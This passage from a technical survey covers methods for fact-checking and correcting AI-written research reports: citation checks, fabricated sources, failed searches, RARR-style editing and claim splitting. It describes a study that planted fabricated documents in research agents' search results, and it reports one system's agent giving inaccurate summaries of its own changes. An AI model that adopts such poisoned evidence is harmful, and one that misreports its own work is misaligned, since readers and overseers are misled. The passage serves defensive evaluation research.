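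| Fault in the report | Checking the cited page only | Searching more widely |
|---|---|---|
| The cited page doesn't contain the claim | Finds the fault | Misses it if other pages confirm the claim |
| The link is invented | Finds the fault, but not whether the claim is true | Can confirm or refute the claim, but may miss the bad link |
| The cited page contradicts the claim | Finds the fault | Usually finds it |
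| The cited page contains the same error | Misses the fault | Finds it if better sources turn up |
| The cited page is out of date | Usually misses the fault | Finds it if newer sources turn up |
| The claim has no citation | Has nothing to check | Can confirm or refute the claim |

In Haque and colleagues' examples, the cited page alone refuted the closing date of the Amazon case, but confirming the purchase of Ansys required other sources.

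Checking a report against its cited pages can also unfairly mark sentences as unsupported. The program that Onweller and colleagues used applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Models often cite this way, but some of those sentences may be the model's own conclusions, which the source would not contain.

*DeepFact* argues that citation checks are too narrow for research reports, because a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or one-sided. This is a good reason to search more widely, but the checker should still read the cited page. If it only establishes whether a claim is true, it will leave readers with links that don't support the claim.

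A practical compromise is to start with the cited page and search further only if necessary. Wu and colleagues built an evaluator that does this for claims that could affect its judgement of a report, with a limit on the extra searching. Its lookups used about 108 million recorded tokens for 360 reports, or 300,000 per report, whereas DeepFact-Eval reads more than 500,000 for a single claim. ReportBench, a benchmark described in *Autonomous Research Agents*, instead compares cited statements with their sources and searches the web for uncited ones.

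Whichever approach it takes, the checker should record its verdict on the claim separately from its verdict on the citation. The Ansys sentence, for example, needs a new link but no rewording.

### Outdated pages and copies

A wider search finds more evidence, including more bad evidence. One SciFact claim is that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The dataset labels it true based on an older study that found no increase. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim because newer studies, with longer follow-up, link long-term use to a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

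The date explains only part of this disagreement. The newer research covers a broader range of conditions, including high blood pressure, so it doesn't directly refute a claim about serious events. Before preferring a newer source, a checker needs to find out whether it measured the same thing as the older one.

The right date for evidence also depends on the claim. A claim about current interest rates needs the latest source, but one about rates in 2019 may be easier to check in a source from that time. *OpenFC* (2026), a fact-checking agent that searches the open web, gives its model a cut-off date for evidence. A cut-off could also help distinguish mistakes in a report from claims that have since gone out of date, such as when a report written in May names a chief executive who resigned in June.

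Pages that copy a claim from each other are harder to notice than old pages. The signs include identical wording, the same unusual number, and links that all lead to one place. A checker can follow those links to the earliest source. If that source gives no basis for the claim, the copies don't support it either.

### Fabricated documents

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested what happens when false documents appear among a research agent's sources. For each of 100 research tasks, a model invented a false conclusion and wrote documents to support it. One false conclusion was that a chemistry program called Gaussian 23 had a new command that solved a problem in modelling catalysts, and that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it.

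The documents came in four styles (paper, blog, news article and forum post) and appeared to come from invented publishers with high, medium or low authority, five at each level. This gave 60 documents per task, and 5,933 across all tasks remained after screening. The researchers added them to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They counted a report as misled only if it presented the false conclusion as its own.

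No report reached the false conclusion when there were no false documents, but 54.7% did when there was one. The next table shows how this share, averaged over the six combinations of agent and model, changed with the conditions. Unless stated otherwise, the false documents looked like papers from high-authority institutions, and the agents could find up to three of them.

| What the researchers varied | Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
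|---|---|
| Number of documents | One: 54.7%; three: 61.0%; five: 58.3% |
| Style | Paper: 61.0%; blog: 53.0%; news: 44.0%; forum post: 37.5% |
| Authority of publisher | High: 61.0%; medium: 57.7%; low: 46.2% |
| Position in search results | Top: 66.2%; bottom: 64.5% |
| Time of appearance | Start: 40.5%; during research: 44.2%; just before writing: 85.5% |

Whether a source looked like a scientific paper made more difference than how authoritative its publisher seemed. This is worrying for a checker that treats academic formatting as a sign of quality.

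Timing had the largest effect, perhaps because an agent that meets a false document early still has time to find better evidence. This seems to conflict with Zhan and colleagues' finding that agents relied more on early findings than on later ones. The results may differ because the false documents answered the research task directly, which ordinary late search results may not do. A checker should therefore question claims that rest on a source found near the end of the search, as well as those based on early findings.

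Adding more documents that repeated the same false conclusion had little effect on these agents. Repetition had more effect on Gemini Deep Research in a separate test, where 27% of its reports adopted the false conclusion with one document and 54% with three. It received the documents as local files instead of search results, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those for the other agents.

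The paper also reports that search-based checking recognised all 5,933 documents as misleading, but the way the documents were selected guaranteed this result, so it is not a measured detection rate. During construction, five models with web search judged each document. If any of them thought the central claim was real, the system rewrote the document and tried again, keeping only documents that all five rejected. The study also gives no false-alarm rate, which would require testing the same models on genuine documents.

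A better test of checking used a separate agent to review DeerFlow's finished reports. It picked out the claims that mattered to the conclusion, searched for evidence on each, and corrected, qualified or removed those that failed. Before the check, 60% to 76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. Afterwards, 20% to 58% still did. When the original agent was told to verify its evidence instead, the share was 37% to 57%. With both methods, it was 15% to 62%, and for one model the combination did worse than either method alone.

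The checking agent's search results contained the same false documents, which was an important handicap. This could easily happen in practice, since a writer and a checker that use the same search engine will often see the same pages. To reduce the risk, the checker can set aside the writer's sources when it answers a question, or look for a primary record that a forger is unlikely to control, such as the official manual for the chemistry program.

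### When a search finds nothing

A failed search does not refute a claim. Three situations often produce one even when the claim is true:

- The evidence is behind a paywall. A checker may be able to read a paper's abstract, but not the table that contains the figure. An earlier free version of the paper or the trial's registry entry may have it.
- The event is recent. Search engines may not have indexed the first reports yet, and older pages can appear to contradict the claim. A company's website might still list the previous chief executive a week after the change.
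- The subject is obscure. The only source might be a local newspaper, a printed book or a page in another language. Thinner Wikipedia articles may partly explain why ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people scored so badly.

A model needs explicit instructions to distinguish missing evidence from contradictory evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, allows the verdict "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. For example, a source that gives 1920 as a company's founding date would refute a claim that it began in 1850, but a source that doesn't mention the date would not. According to the paper, without this rule a model treats missing evidence as contradiction and overstates the number of false claims. *OpenFC* likewise uses "not enough information" when its agent can't find reliable evidence or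 finds only indirect evidence.

Zhu, Li and colleagues applied two standards of evidence in the same study. They told the five models that a document could count as misleading if neither the model's memory nor a web search supported its main claim. A genuine but obscure finding could fail that test. The people who audited the 100 false conclusions required more than a failed web search. Either an authoritative source had to contradict the conclusion directly, or the conclusion had to be absent from a record that should be complete.

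Finding nothing can justify a "no" when the records are complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for this. The source must be complete for the area it covers, and that area must include everything the question asks about. The second condition can be written as S(*q*) ⊆ S(*E*), where S(*q*) is the scope of the question and S(*E*) is the scope of the evidence.

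Suppose the question is whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and the checker finds the phrase in none of the titles they read. If they read every title in the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If they read only the top 20 search results, or even a complete index of the main track, the answer is unknown, because a matching paper could be missing from the results or be in another track.

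Min, Edemacu and colleagues tested models from three families on 5,000 artificial examples of this kind and 1,599 based on conference proceedings and drug labels. The models often treated partial evidence as complete, especially when the text only implied that something was missing. Changing the prompt didn't reliably help, and mostly replaced unjustified "no" answers with unnecessary "unknown" ones.

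Web searches nearly always return partial lists, so they are weak evidence that something does not exist. Even a complete search of one trial registry can only show that this registry contains no trial of a drug in children.

People can make this mistake too. According to one report in *DeepFact*, 75% of US participants in a 2024 trial called PILLAR preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. An expert marked the claim as contradicted. The cited press release didn't mention the trial, and the trial registry listed an expected completion date of December 2025. But a trial can publish interim results before it ends, so the claim could still be true even though the cited source doesn't support it.

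When a search doesn't answer the question, the checker should save its queries and list the pages it opened or failed to open. Someone with a library subscription can then read a paywalled paper, and the checker can repeat a search about a recent event after a few weeks.

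## Deciding what the answers show and correcting the report

Once the checker has found an answer, or has searched and found none, it has to decide what that means for the claim and then change the report. Both steps can introduce mistakes. A checker may treat a missing page as proof of an error, or fix one sentence but leave a conclusion that depended on it unchanged.

### Separate verdicts on the claim and its citation

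"Contradicted" and "not settled" need to be separate verdicts because they lead to different edits. The source that contradicts a claim often supplies the correction. For example, the page that refutes February 2024 as the end of the Amazon case also gives the right date. A claim that is not settled has no known correction, so a checker that treats it as contradicted will delete a statement that may be true or look for another value to replace it.

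The evaluator that Wu and colleagues built for research reports gives two verdicts on each claim it checks. The citation verdict relies only on the pages that the report cites for the claim, while the fact verdict can use anything the checker finds. Either verdict can be "supported", "partial", "contradicted" or "insufficient material", and the citation verdict can also be "not cited". The checker settles the citation verdict before it searches more widely, so a supporting page found later can't improve that verdict.

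Wu and colleagues use these verdicts to score reports, but the combinations also indicate which correction a claim needs:

| Citation | Fact | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient material | Supported | Amazon's share count, which the cited page never mentions | Keep the claim and replace the citation |
| Contradicted | Contradicted | The closing date of the Amazon case | Replace the date and keep the citation |
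| Supported | Contradicted | The Great Wall seen from the Moon, citing a travel site with the same error | Replace or delete the claim, and drop the citation |
| Partial | Partial | "The drug reduces heart attacks", from a trial of people with diabetes | Narrow the claim to what the evidence covers |
| Insufficient material | Insufficient material | A figure behind a paywall | Qualify the claim or delete it |

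The checker's instructions guard against false contradictions. Any verdict except "insufficient material" or "not cited" must list the passages behind it, and the checker may not rely on its memory or on search snippets. One instruction reads, "Failed acquisition is not contradiction." Measurements made under different conditions don't count as contradictions either. For example, in the report on removing alcohol from wine, the cited study gives operating conditions for a different technology. That undermines the citation, but the report's temperatures for a spinning cone column could still be right.

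A checker can also pass a false claim because the right number appears in the source. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft that swapped two values from a company's accounts, attaching each to the wrong accounting concept. A general check found both numbers in the accounts and did not correct the error. Before accepting a figure, the checker has to confirm which company, period, unit and concept it refers to.

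### How RARR searches and corrects

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described what was probably the first search-and-correct procedure meant for text from any model on any subject. Most of its steps ran on PaLM, a Google model from 2022. One of the worked examples in its prompts is a passage about the nose, which states that airflow switches between the nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. RARR handles such a passage in five steps:

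1. It writes questions that cover everything in the passage needing support, such as how often the nostrils switch. It does this three times and pools the questions.
2. It searches Google for each question, cuts the top five pages into passages of up to four sentences, and keeps the passage most relevant to the question.
3. It runs an agreement test. The model states the answer that the draft implies and the answer that the evidence implies, then decides whether they agree. Here the evidence gives about two hours, so they don't.
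4. If they disagree, the model identifies the words to change and rewrites the text with as few other changes as possible. The program rejects very large edits.
5. After going through all the evidence, it selects up to five passages as sources for the revised text.

The example changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" but keeps the words "when you sleep". The evidence gives a general average and doesn't mention sleep, so even the edit given as a model makes a claim about sleep that the source doesn't support.

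Gao and colleagues judge a revision on two measures. Attribution is the share of sentences that the selected sources fully support. Annotators put "According to these sources" before each sentence and decide whether the result is true. Preservation is

*I* × max(1 − *L*/*n*, 0),

where *I* is 1 if the revision completely keeps the original's intent and 0 otherwise, *L* is the number of single-character changes, and *n* is the length of the original in characters. Changing 2016 to 2015 in a passage of 131 characters gives 1 − 1/131, or about 0.99. An editor needs to do well on both measures, because it could reach 100% attribution by replacing the whole text with a copied web page.

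In the main test, RARR and two other editing systems revised 150 passages that PaLM had written to answer factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent kept | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90% | 83.1% |
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 16% | 10.4% |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 26% | 21.1% |

EFEC reached the highest attribution, largely by cutting passages down to a single sentence, which is easier to support than several. It had been trained on single sentences. LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, found its own sources, so its starting figure differs. It also tended to change the writing style. Gao and colleagues point out that neither system was designed for this task.

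RARR's gain was modest, and more than half of the sentences still lacked full support from the sources after its corrections. Gao and colleagues edited 30 passages by hand until every sentence had support and still achieved a preservation score of 88%, so much better corrections were possible without rewriting everything. The questions were probably not the main obstacle, because they fully covered more than 80% of the 40 passages the researchers inspected. Search worked well for named people, films and events but often failed for abstract or general claims.

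### Searching with questions or with the draft's words

Gao and colleagues also tried searching with each sentence of the draft, and with the whole passage, instead of with questions. They scored the results with an automatic version of attribution, in which a model estimates how strongly the best source supports each sentence.

| Search query | Attribution before editing | After editing | Gain |
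|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 45.6 | 54.9 | 9.3 |
| Each sentence of the draft | 49.1 | 52.1 | 3.0 |
| Whole passage | 45.4 | 47.2 | 1.8 |

The gains exaggerate the advantage of questions over sentences. Pages found by searching with the draft's sentences agreed with it more often before editing, which left less room for improvement. After editing, questions led by 2.8 points, and on a score that combines attribution with preservation the two were almost level (68.1 and 67.8). Questions had a clearer advantage on answers from a dialogue, where they gained 10.6 points and sentences gained 0.6. They also depended less on Wikipedia. When the researchers removed it from the search results, the combined score fell by 3.8 points with questions and 7.5 with sentences, presumably because many of PaLM's passages resemble Wikipedia articles.

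A page may agree with the draft because it contains the same mistake, so more agreement doesn't necessarily mean the draft is more accurate. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a draft stating that Georgia is called the Peach State but California produces the most peaches. Searching with that sentence found an article containing the same claim. Searching with the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had replaced California as the top producer.

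The example is less convincing than it looks because the newer article seems to be wrong. US Department of Agriculture figures put California far ahead of South Carolina. The neutral question avoided a page that repeated the draft's claim, but following its answer would have turned a true claim into a false one. RARR accepts a claim if any one source supports it, and has no step for weighing sources that disagree. A checker that finds two conflicting articles should look for the crop statistics before it edits the claim.

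### Edits that went wrong

Two other published failures show what can go wrong after the search. In one, the draft correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC from 1988. RARR found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV while keeping the original dates. The page was accurate about where people could watch the series now, but the draft was about which network first broadcast it, and the agreement test did not detect the difference.

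Results were worse without the agreement test, because RARR then had to revise the text to fit every piece of evidence. In one example, the original sentence said that starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef on ocean currents. Given a general page on how ships' ballast water spreads invasive species, RARR changed the sentence to say that the starfish arrived in ballast water. On the Natural Questions passages, removing the test lowered the automatic attribution score after editing from 54.9 to 50.6, and the edits changed the text more.

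RARR's other failure was to correct a fact without correcting the conclusion that depended on it. The question was whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, and the draft answer was that he has five fingers, so one hand is enough. RARR correctly changed the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand. The edit therefore made a consistent argument contradict itself.

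The other editors shared this weakness with passages of reasoning. Gao and colleagues had PaLM answer yes-no questions from the passages before and after revision, and its accuracy fell by up to 2.6% with all three editors. But RARR's edits to the factual passages raised the accuracy of short answers by about 5%.

### Finding the claims that depend on a correction

The Homer Simpson example shows a problem later called revision propagation, which *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) describes as applying a local edit and updating whatever depends on it. The dependent text often doesn't repeat the corrected detail. If a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, a program can find every "215", but a sentence calling the dataset "neither tiny nor sprawling" may also need to change.

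*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested five language-model editors on artificial research papers in which one fact had changed. The editors updated nearly all the sentences that repeated the number or used a standard label such as "medium-scale". Of the 461 sentences with looser wording, the weakest editor updated 15% and the best, a Claude Opus model, updated 70%. Opus updated only 56% when asked to write a plan first. Such wording is also common in real papers. In 37% of 199 recent papers about datasets and benchmarks, a model found descriptions that depended on a number.

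One remedy is to map the dependencies before editing. *LEDGER* (2026), a document-editing system, builds a graph that includes indirect references. In its example, the graph links an edited theorem about revenue to later passages that call it "our main theorem" or "the optimality guarantee". The graph that Wu and colleagues extract from each report distinguishes necessary premises, without which an inference fails, from contributory ones, which only strengthen it. The checker has to reconsider a conclusion from scratch if a necessary premise is false, but more cautious wording may be enough if the false premise is only contributory.

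There is reason to treat each dependent claim as a new item to check, rather than have a model rewrite them all automatically. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) tested a procedure that revised conclusions whenever an earlier claim changed. Answers got worse in five of six comparisons, including a drop of 4.2 points on one benchmark with Claude Haiku 4.5. These were short answers to questions that combine several facts, so the result may not carry over to reports.

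### When an edit does more harm than good

Every correction risks damaging something that was right. Guo and colleagues express the trade-off as an expected gain:

*G* = *mf* − (1 − *m*)*d*.

Revising is worthwhile on average if *m* is at least *d*/(*f* + *d*), where *m* is the share of required facts that the draft misses or gets wrong, *f* is the share of those facts that revision recovers, and *d* is the share of correct facts that revision damages.

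They measured *f* and *d* on short answers to financial questions, using three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Chain-of-Verification and RARR used evidence supplied with the questions instead of searching for it. The last column is the result of applying the formula to the average rates.

| Method | Recovered (*f*) | Damaged (*d*) | Break-even *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general check and revision | 8.1% | 6.7% | 45% |
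| Chain-of-Verification | 11.7% | 4.8% | 29% |
| RARR | 13.8% | 2.4% | 15% |

Suppose a report makes 100 claims and ten are wrong. At RARR's rates, revision would fix about 1.4 of the ten and damage about 2.2 of the other 90, leaving the report slightly worse. A stronger model with better evidence would presumably fix more claims and damage fewer, but when most claims are right, even a low rate of damage can cancel the benefit.

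Guo and colleagues' own method, Calibrated Answer Repair (CAR), first estimates whether revision is likely to help, and leaves the draft alone if it isn't. If it is, CAR points the model to the relevant evidence or the suspect words and allows the model only to add a missing fact or replace the faulty part. CAR recovered 14.6% of the missed facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones.

The limit on edits mattered a lot. In a test of 135 questions with one model, CAR got 48 right. When the model could rewrite freely, it got only 37 right, fewer than the 42 in the untouched drafts. In a larger test with a different model, removing the limit lowered the score by 4 points. CAR needs hundreds of worked examples with known errors to calibrate its estimates. Few people checking a report will have these, but they can still restrict each edit to the faulty words, since that requires no calibration.

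### Keep, qualify, replace or delete

These results suggest the following procedure for correcting a report:

1. Record the verdicts on the claim and its citation, along with the passages behind them.
2. List the claims that depend on the faulty one, including those that refer to it in different words.
3. Choose an edit. Keep a supported claim, repairing its citation if necessary. Qualify a claim that goes further than its evidence. Replace a contradicted detail if a reliable source gives the right one, and otherwise delete the claim.
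4. Change only the affected words, and attach the source that supports the new version.
5. Check the changed sentences again, then question each dependent claim on the list.

The hardest decision is what to do with unsettled claims. RARR tends to keep them, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves some invented claims in the text. *SERC* (2026), a later correction method, keeps supported claims, corrects contradicted ones and deletes any for which it finds no evidence. This removes more invented claims, but also true ones whose sources the search missed.

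A report can tell readers what the checker couldn't confirm. If a company's market share appears only in a press release, the report can attribute the figure to the company. If a claim has no source and nothing else in the report depends on it, the writer can delete it without losing much. If the main recommendation depends on the claim, the recommendation needs a qualification too, or somebody has to find better evidence.

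Human reviewers also qualified claims more often than they made any other type of correction in *DealsFlow* (2026), a system that writes reports on possible venture-capital investments. They made 29 corrections to 20 reports. Twelve qualified overstated or partly supported claims, eight removed or replaced unsupported ones, and three repaired citations. The other six added important issues that the reports had left out, which a check of existing claims would not normally find. Two unsupported statements remained after the corrections.

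### New errors in corrected reports

Studies of long reports confirm that corrections introduce new errors, though most of the evidence comes from agents that rewrite the whole text. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested nearly always made the requested fix, but lost other content and citations. Two remedies had mixed effects. For OpenAI's agent, on 75 questions, the share of previously covered items that got worse fell from 30% to 16% when another model turned the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan, and to 11% when a separate model made the revision. But the share of cited claims supported by their sources dropped by 26 percentage points with the plan and 30 with the separate model, more than the 22-point drop with neither.

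Repeated corrections can also undo each other. Perplexity's agent satisfied about 90% of the requests after its first revision, but by the fourth version of the report, only 66% of all the requests made so far were still satisfied. Across the five agents, giving several requests at once caused less damage to other content than giving one, so it seems better to collect corrections and make them together. Having a program insert the replacement sentences into the original text is safer still, because it leaves every other sentence unchanged.

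The claim-by-claim check that Zhu and colleagues added to DeerFlow is closer to the procedure above. But the study scored only whether reports adopted the planted false conclusion, so it didn't measure how many sound claims the check damaged.

If a correction changes a total, a growth rate or a comparison, the checker should redo the arithmetic as well as look for the number in a source. *PaperAnchor* (2026) examined figures that AI agents had added while revising research papers in response to reviewers. In a random sample, two models independently labelled 13 figures as wrong and 193 as correct. The agents' errors in such revisions were small and plausible, such as an effect in the wrong unit, a rate with a different denominator, or a rounding slip after subtracting rounded values. Looking the figures up among stored results caught only one of the 13, because newly calculated figures aren't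 stored there. Recalculating them from the data caught 12, with about as many false alarms.

A checker can recheck a corrected report without starting again. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks proofs in statistics papers, reset only the results whose text had changed, then reconnected them to the results that relied on them. For three published papers, this took 54 to 88 minutes and cost between 23% and 86% as much as the first check, depending on how much had changed. A separate fact check found errors in every report that the system's coordinating agent wrote about its work, including those written after a correction. One of the more serious kinds of error was a suggested correction that none of the reviews had proposed. So if a checker adds a summary of its changes to the report, that summary also needs checking against the record.

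## When splitting a claim into questions helps and when it hurts

Methods such as FActScore and DeepVerifier check a text in pieces. Some split a claim into sub-claims, smaller statements that the checker judges one at a time, and others ask several questions about the claim. This can catch one wrong detail in an otherwise correct sentence, but each piece is another chance to wrongly flag a correct claim.

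### The cost of each extra part

Suppose a true claim has *k* parts, the checker wrongly rejects each part with probability *f*, and it flags the whole claim if it rejects any part. If the errors are independent, all the parts pass with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so the checker wrongly flags the claim with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

| Parts (*k*) | True claims flagged if *f* = 1% | True claims flagged if *f* = 5% |
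|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 18.5% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 33.7% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% |

Splitting can help the checker catch more false claims. Suppose one of a claim's four parts is wrong, and the checker notices the error 60% of the time when it reads the whole claim but 80% of the time when it sees that part alone (both values are invented). If the false-alarm rate *f* is 5% for each true part, checking the parts separately flags the claim with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.95³, or about 83%. About three points of that come from cases where the checker misses the actual error but raises a false alarm on at least one of the three true parts.

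Whether splitting is worthwhile depends on how many claims are false. If 10 claims in 100 are false, splitting them all catches about two more errors and raises about 12 more false alarms. If 50 are false, it catches about 11 more errors and raises about seven more false alarms. With these values, the extra errors caught outnumber the extra false alarms only if more than 37% of the claims are false. If missing an error is five times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold drops to about 11%. Splitting is therefore better suited to claims that already look risky than to a whole report.

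The calculation assumes that a part is as likely to cause a false alarm as a whole claim. Parts are often easier to judge, which would lower *f*. With four parts, *f* would have to fall to about 1.3% to keep the false-alarm rate for the whole claim at 5%.

Errors are rarely independent. If all four parts depend on the same page and it won't open, they fail together and the rate for the claim stays at 5%, whereas it reaches 20% if the errors never coincide. Correlation also reduces the benefit of asking about the same detail twice. If two questions each miss an error 20% of the time, both will miss it 4% of the time if they are independent, but 20% of the time if the same outdated page misleads the checker both times.

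How the verdicts are combined also matters. *DecMetrics* (2025) found that splitting claims slightly lowered the performance of several checkers. It attributes the drop to the rule that a claim counts as supported only if every part is, because some parts are minor details that are hard to verify. A report checker can instead keep a separate verdict for each part, though someone still has to review the false alarms.

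### What happened when researchers split whole texts

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared checking texts whole with checking them in pieces. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split the texts using three different prompts. The FActScore prompt is designed to produce the smallest possible facts, the VeriScore prompt to produce only statements that evidence can test, and the third prompt comes from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims. The system then searched for evidence on each sub-claim, and a checker scored from 0 to 1 how well the evidence supported it.

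Hu and colleagues combined the scores with a harmonic mean and accepted the text if the result was above 0.5. This is less strict than requiring every part to pass, but one very low score can still get a short text rejected. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 have a harmonic mean of about 0.17.

The next table covers two sets of chatbot answers checked by GPT-4o-mini. FELM has 184 fairly short answers from ChatGPT, and BingChat has 396 answers that are about five times as long. The last two columns are calculated from the published balanced accuracy and recall.

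| Answers and splitting prompt | Sub-claims per answer | Unsupported answers caught | Supported answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FELM, not split | 1 | 52% | 21% |
| FELM, VeriScore | 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| FELM, WiCE | 5.4 | 68% | 39% |
| FELM, FActScore | 8.7 | 68% | 53% |
| BingChat, not split | 1 | 26% | 16% |
| BingChat, WiCE | 18.3 | 48% | 36% |
| BingChat, VeriScore | 23.2 | 57% | 49% |
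| BingChat, FActScore | 57.6 | 82% | 83% |

False alarms increase roughly as the formula predicts. On FELM, a false-alarm rate of 7% to 9% per sub-claim would produce all three results for split answers. When the number of sub-claims rose from about five to nearly nine, the checker caught almost no more unsupported answers but wrongly flagged many more supported ones. On BingChat, with the finest split, the checker flagged about four fifths of answers whether or not they were supported, so its flags didn't help identify the unsupported ones.

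Splitting had the opposite effect on MiniCheck, a smaller model trained to compare claims with documents, when it checked the same long answers. Without splitting, it flagged 77% of the supported answers and 81% of the unsupported ones. With FActScore's 58 sub-claims, it flagged only 13% of the supported answers and 14% of the unsupported ones. This is probably because MiniCheck compares a text with one search result at a time, and a single result often supports a simple fact but rarely a whole answer. So splitting can lower false alarms if the checker can't handle the whole text, though here it also made the checker miss most of the unsupported answers.

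### Long claims and weak checkers

FActScore's prompt split single claims from Wikipedia into about four sub-claims each. Splitting raised balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% for AlignScore, a weak checker, but lowered it from 80.0% to 71.1% for MiniCheck, which was much better at this task.

Hu and colleagues explain such differences as a trade-off, which they write as

gain = *A*(parts) × (1 − *E*) − *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*).

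Here *A* is the checker's accuracy without other errors, *E* is the combined error from splitting and from many searches, and *e* is the error from a single search. Suppose *E* is 0.20 and *e* is 0.05. Splitting raises the overall accuracy of a weak checker, with *A* of 0.85 on parts and 0.60 on whole claims, by 0.11. It lowers that of a strong checker, with *A* of 0.92 and 0.85, by about 0.07, because easier questions help a strong checker less. These values are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure *E* or *e*, so the formula is an untested explanation of their results.

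The pattern also has exceptions. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest checker on FELM, yet its balanced accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.3% with VeriScore's sub-claims. It fell to 57.9% with FActScore's. How finely the prompt split the answers mattered as much as the checker's strength.

Text length had a clearer effect. Hu and colleagues built 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences from the BingChat data and had GPT-4o split each into a fixed number of parts. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, F1 was highest with no more parts than sentences. A checker that already works sentence by sentence would therefore often do better not to split the sentences further.

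An earlier test found little benefit from splitting sentences further. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the MiniCheck model, compared checking whole claims with checking sub-claims on nine datasets that supplied the evidence. Most claims had two to four sub-claims, and a claim passed only if all of its sub-claims did. Splitting changed GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% but roughly doubled the cost. For seven specialised checkers, balanced accuracy changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. Splitting could still have caught more errors while raising more false alarms, because the two effects can cancel out in the average.

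One of the paper's examples shows how splitting a claim can help. A summary states that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour one. Asking about each excuse separately makes the error obvious. But a capable model can make the same distinction while reading the whole sentence, which may be why GPT-4 gained so little from splitting.

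MiniCheck also notes that splitting a claim may still be necessary for finding evidence, even where it doesn't help with judging that evidence. A search for a sentence with four facts may return pages on only one of them.

### Faults that splitting introduces

Hu and colleagues examined cases where the checker was right about the whole text and wrong after splitting. They found four kinds of fault:

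- Omission. A sentence stated that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The sub-claims kept both numbers but dropped the reason.
- Ambiguity. "The bacterium was discovered by Robert Koch" no longer specifies that the bacterium causes tuberculosis.
- Over-splitting. From an answer about a Russian fighter jet, the model extracted "I am an AI language model" as a claim to check.
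- Altered meaning. A false claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank became a true one, that they did not.

The last fault is the most dangerous for a report checker because the model silently corrects the error before anyone can check it. FActScore's prompt mostly caused over-splitting, while VeriScore's more often left out information. GPT-4o assigned these labels, and people agreed with it on 83% of a sample of 100.

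Asking GPT-4o to review and repair the sub-claims helped, especially when they had been produced with FActScore's prompt. On FELM, balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. But the review could also find that a text needed no splitting, so part of the improvement may have come from splitting less.

Adding missing context to an ambiguous sub-claim makes it clearer, but can also change what the checker has to judge. "He was a director" might become "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", where the added date makes a true sub-claim false. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) therefore gives the checker both the short sub-claim and a version with context. The checker uses the longer version to identify the subject, but judges only the short one.

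In a test on biographies by 12 language models, checking each short claim together with a version that added context changed 17% of the verdicts compared with checking the short claims alone. Nearly all the changes were from false to true. For example, the checker rejected "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family" on its own, probably because several princes have had that name, but accepted it when given the context. The checker also accepted the true sub-claim "He began his wrestling career" even though the added context gave the man another wrestler's name. It rejected that claim when given only the version with context.

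These changes look like corrected false alarms, but Wanner and colleagues didn't measure how many of the new verdicts were right. Longer context could also make a checker more likely to accept false statements. The checker was a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, which may have handled ambiguity worse than a current model would.

Splitting itself seems to have become more reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 sub-claims and found only one that misrepresented the original answer, though another 13 (3.2%) made no sense without context. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 split passages. Most were minor, and five had slightly changed the meaning. But at a rate of 3.2% per sub-claim, about 12% of claims with four parts would have at least one part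 that makes no sense without context.

### Learning how far to split

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) argues that each checker works best with sub-claims containing a certain number of facts. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident when each sub-claim contained one fact, while a version of T5 trained for fact-checking was most confident with four. Always prompting for single facts would therefore suit the first model but not the second.

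DyDecomp trains a small network to decide whether to split each sub-claim in two. The reward is the increase in the checker's confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". Training therefore doesn't require claims already labeled true or false, but it can reward a split that makes the checker more confident in a wrong answer.

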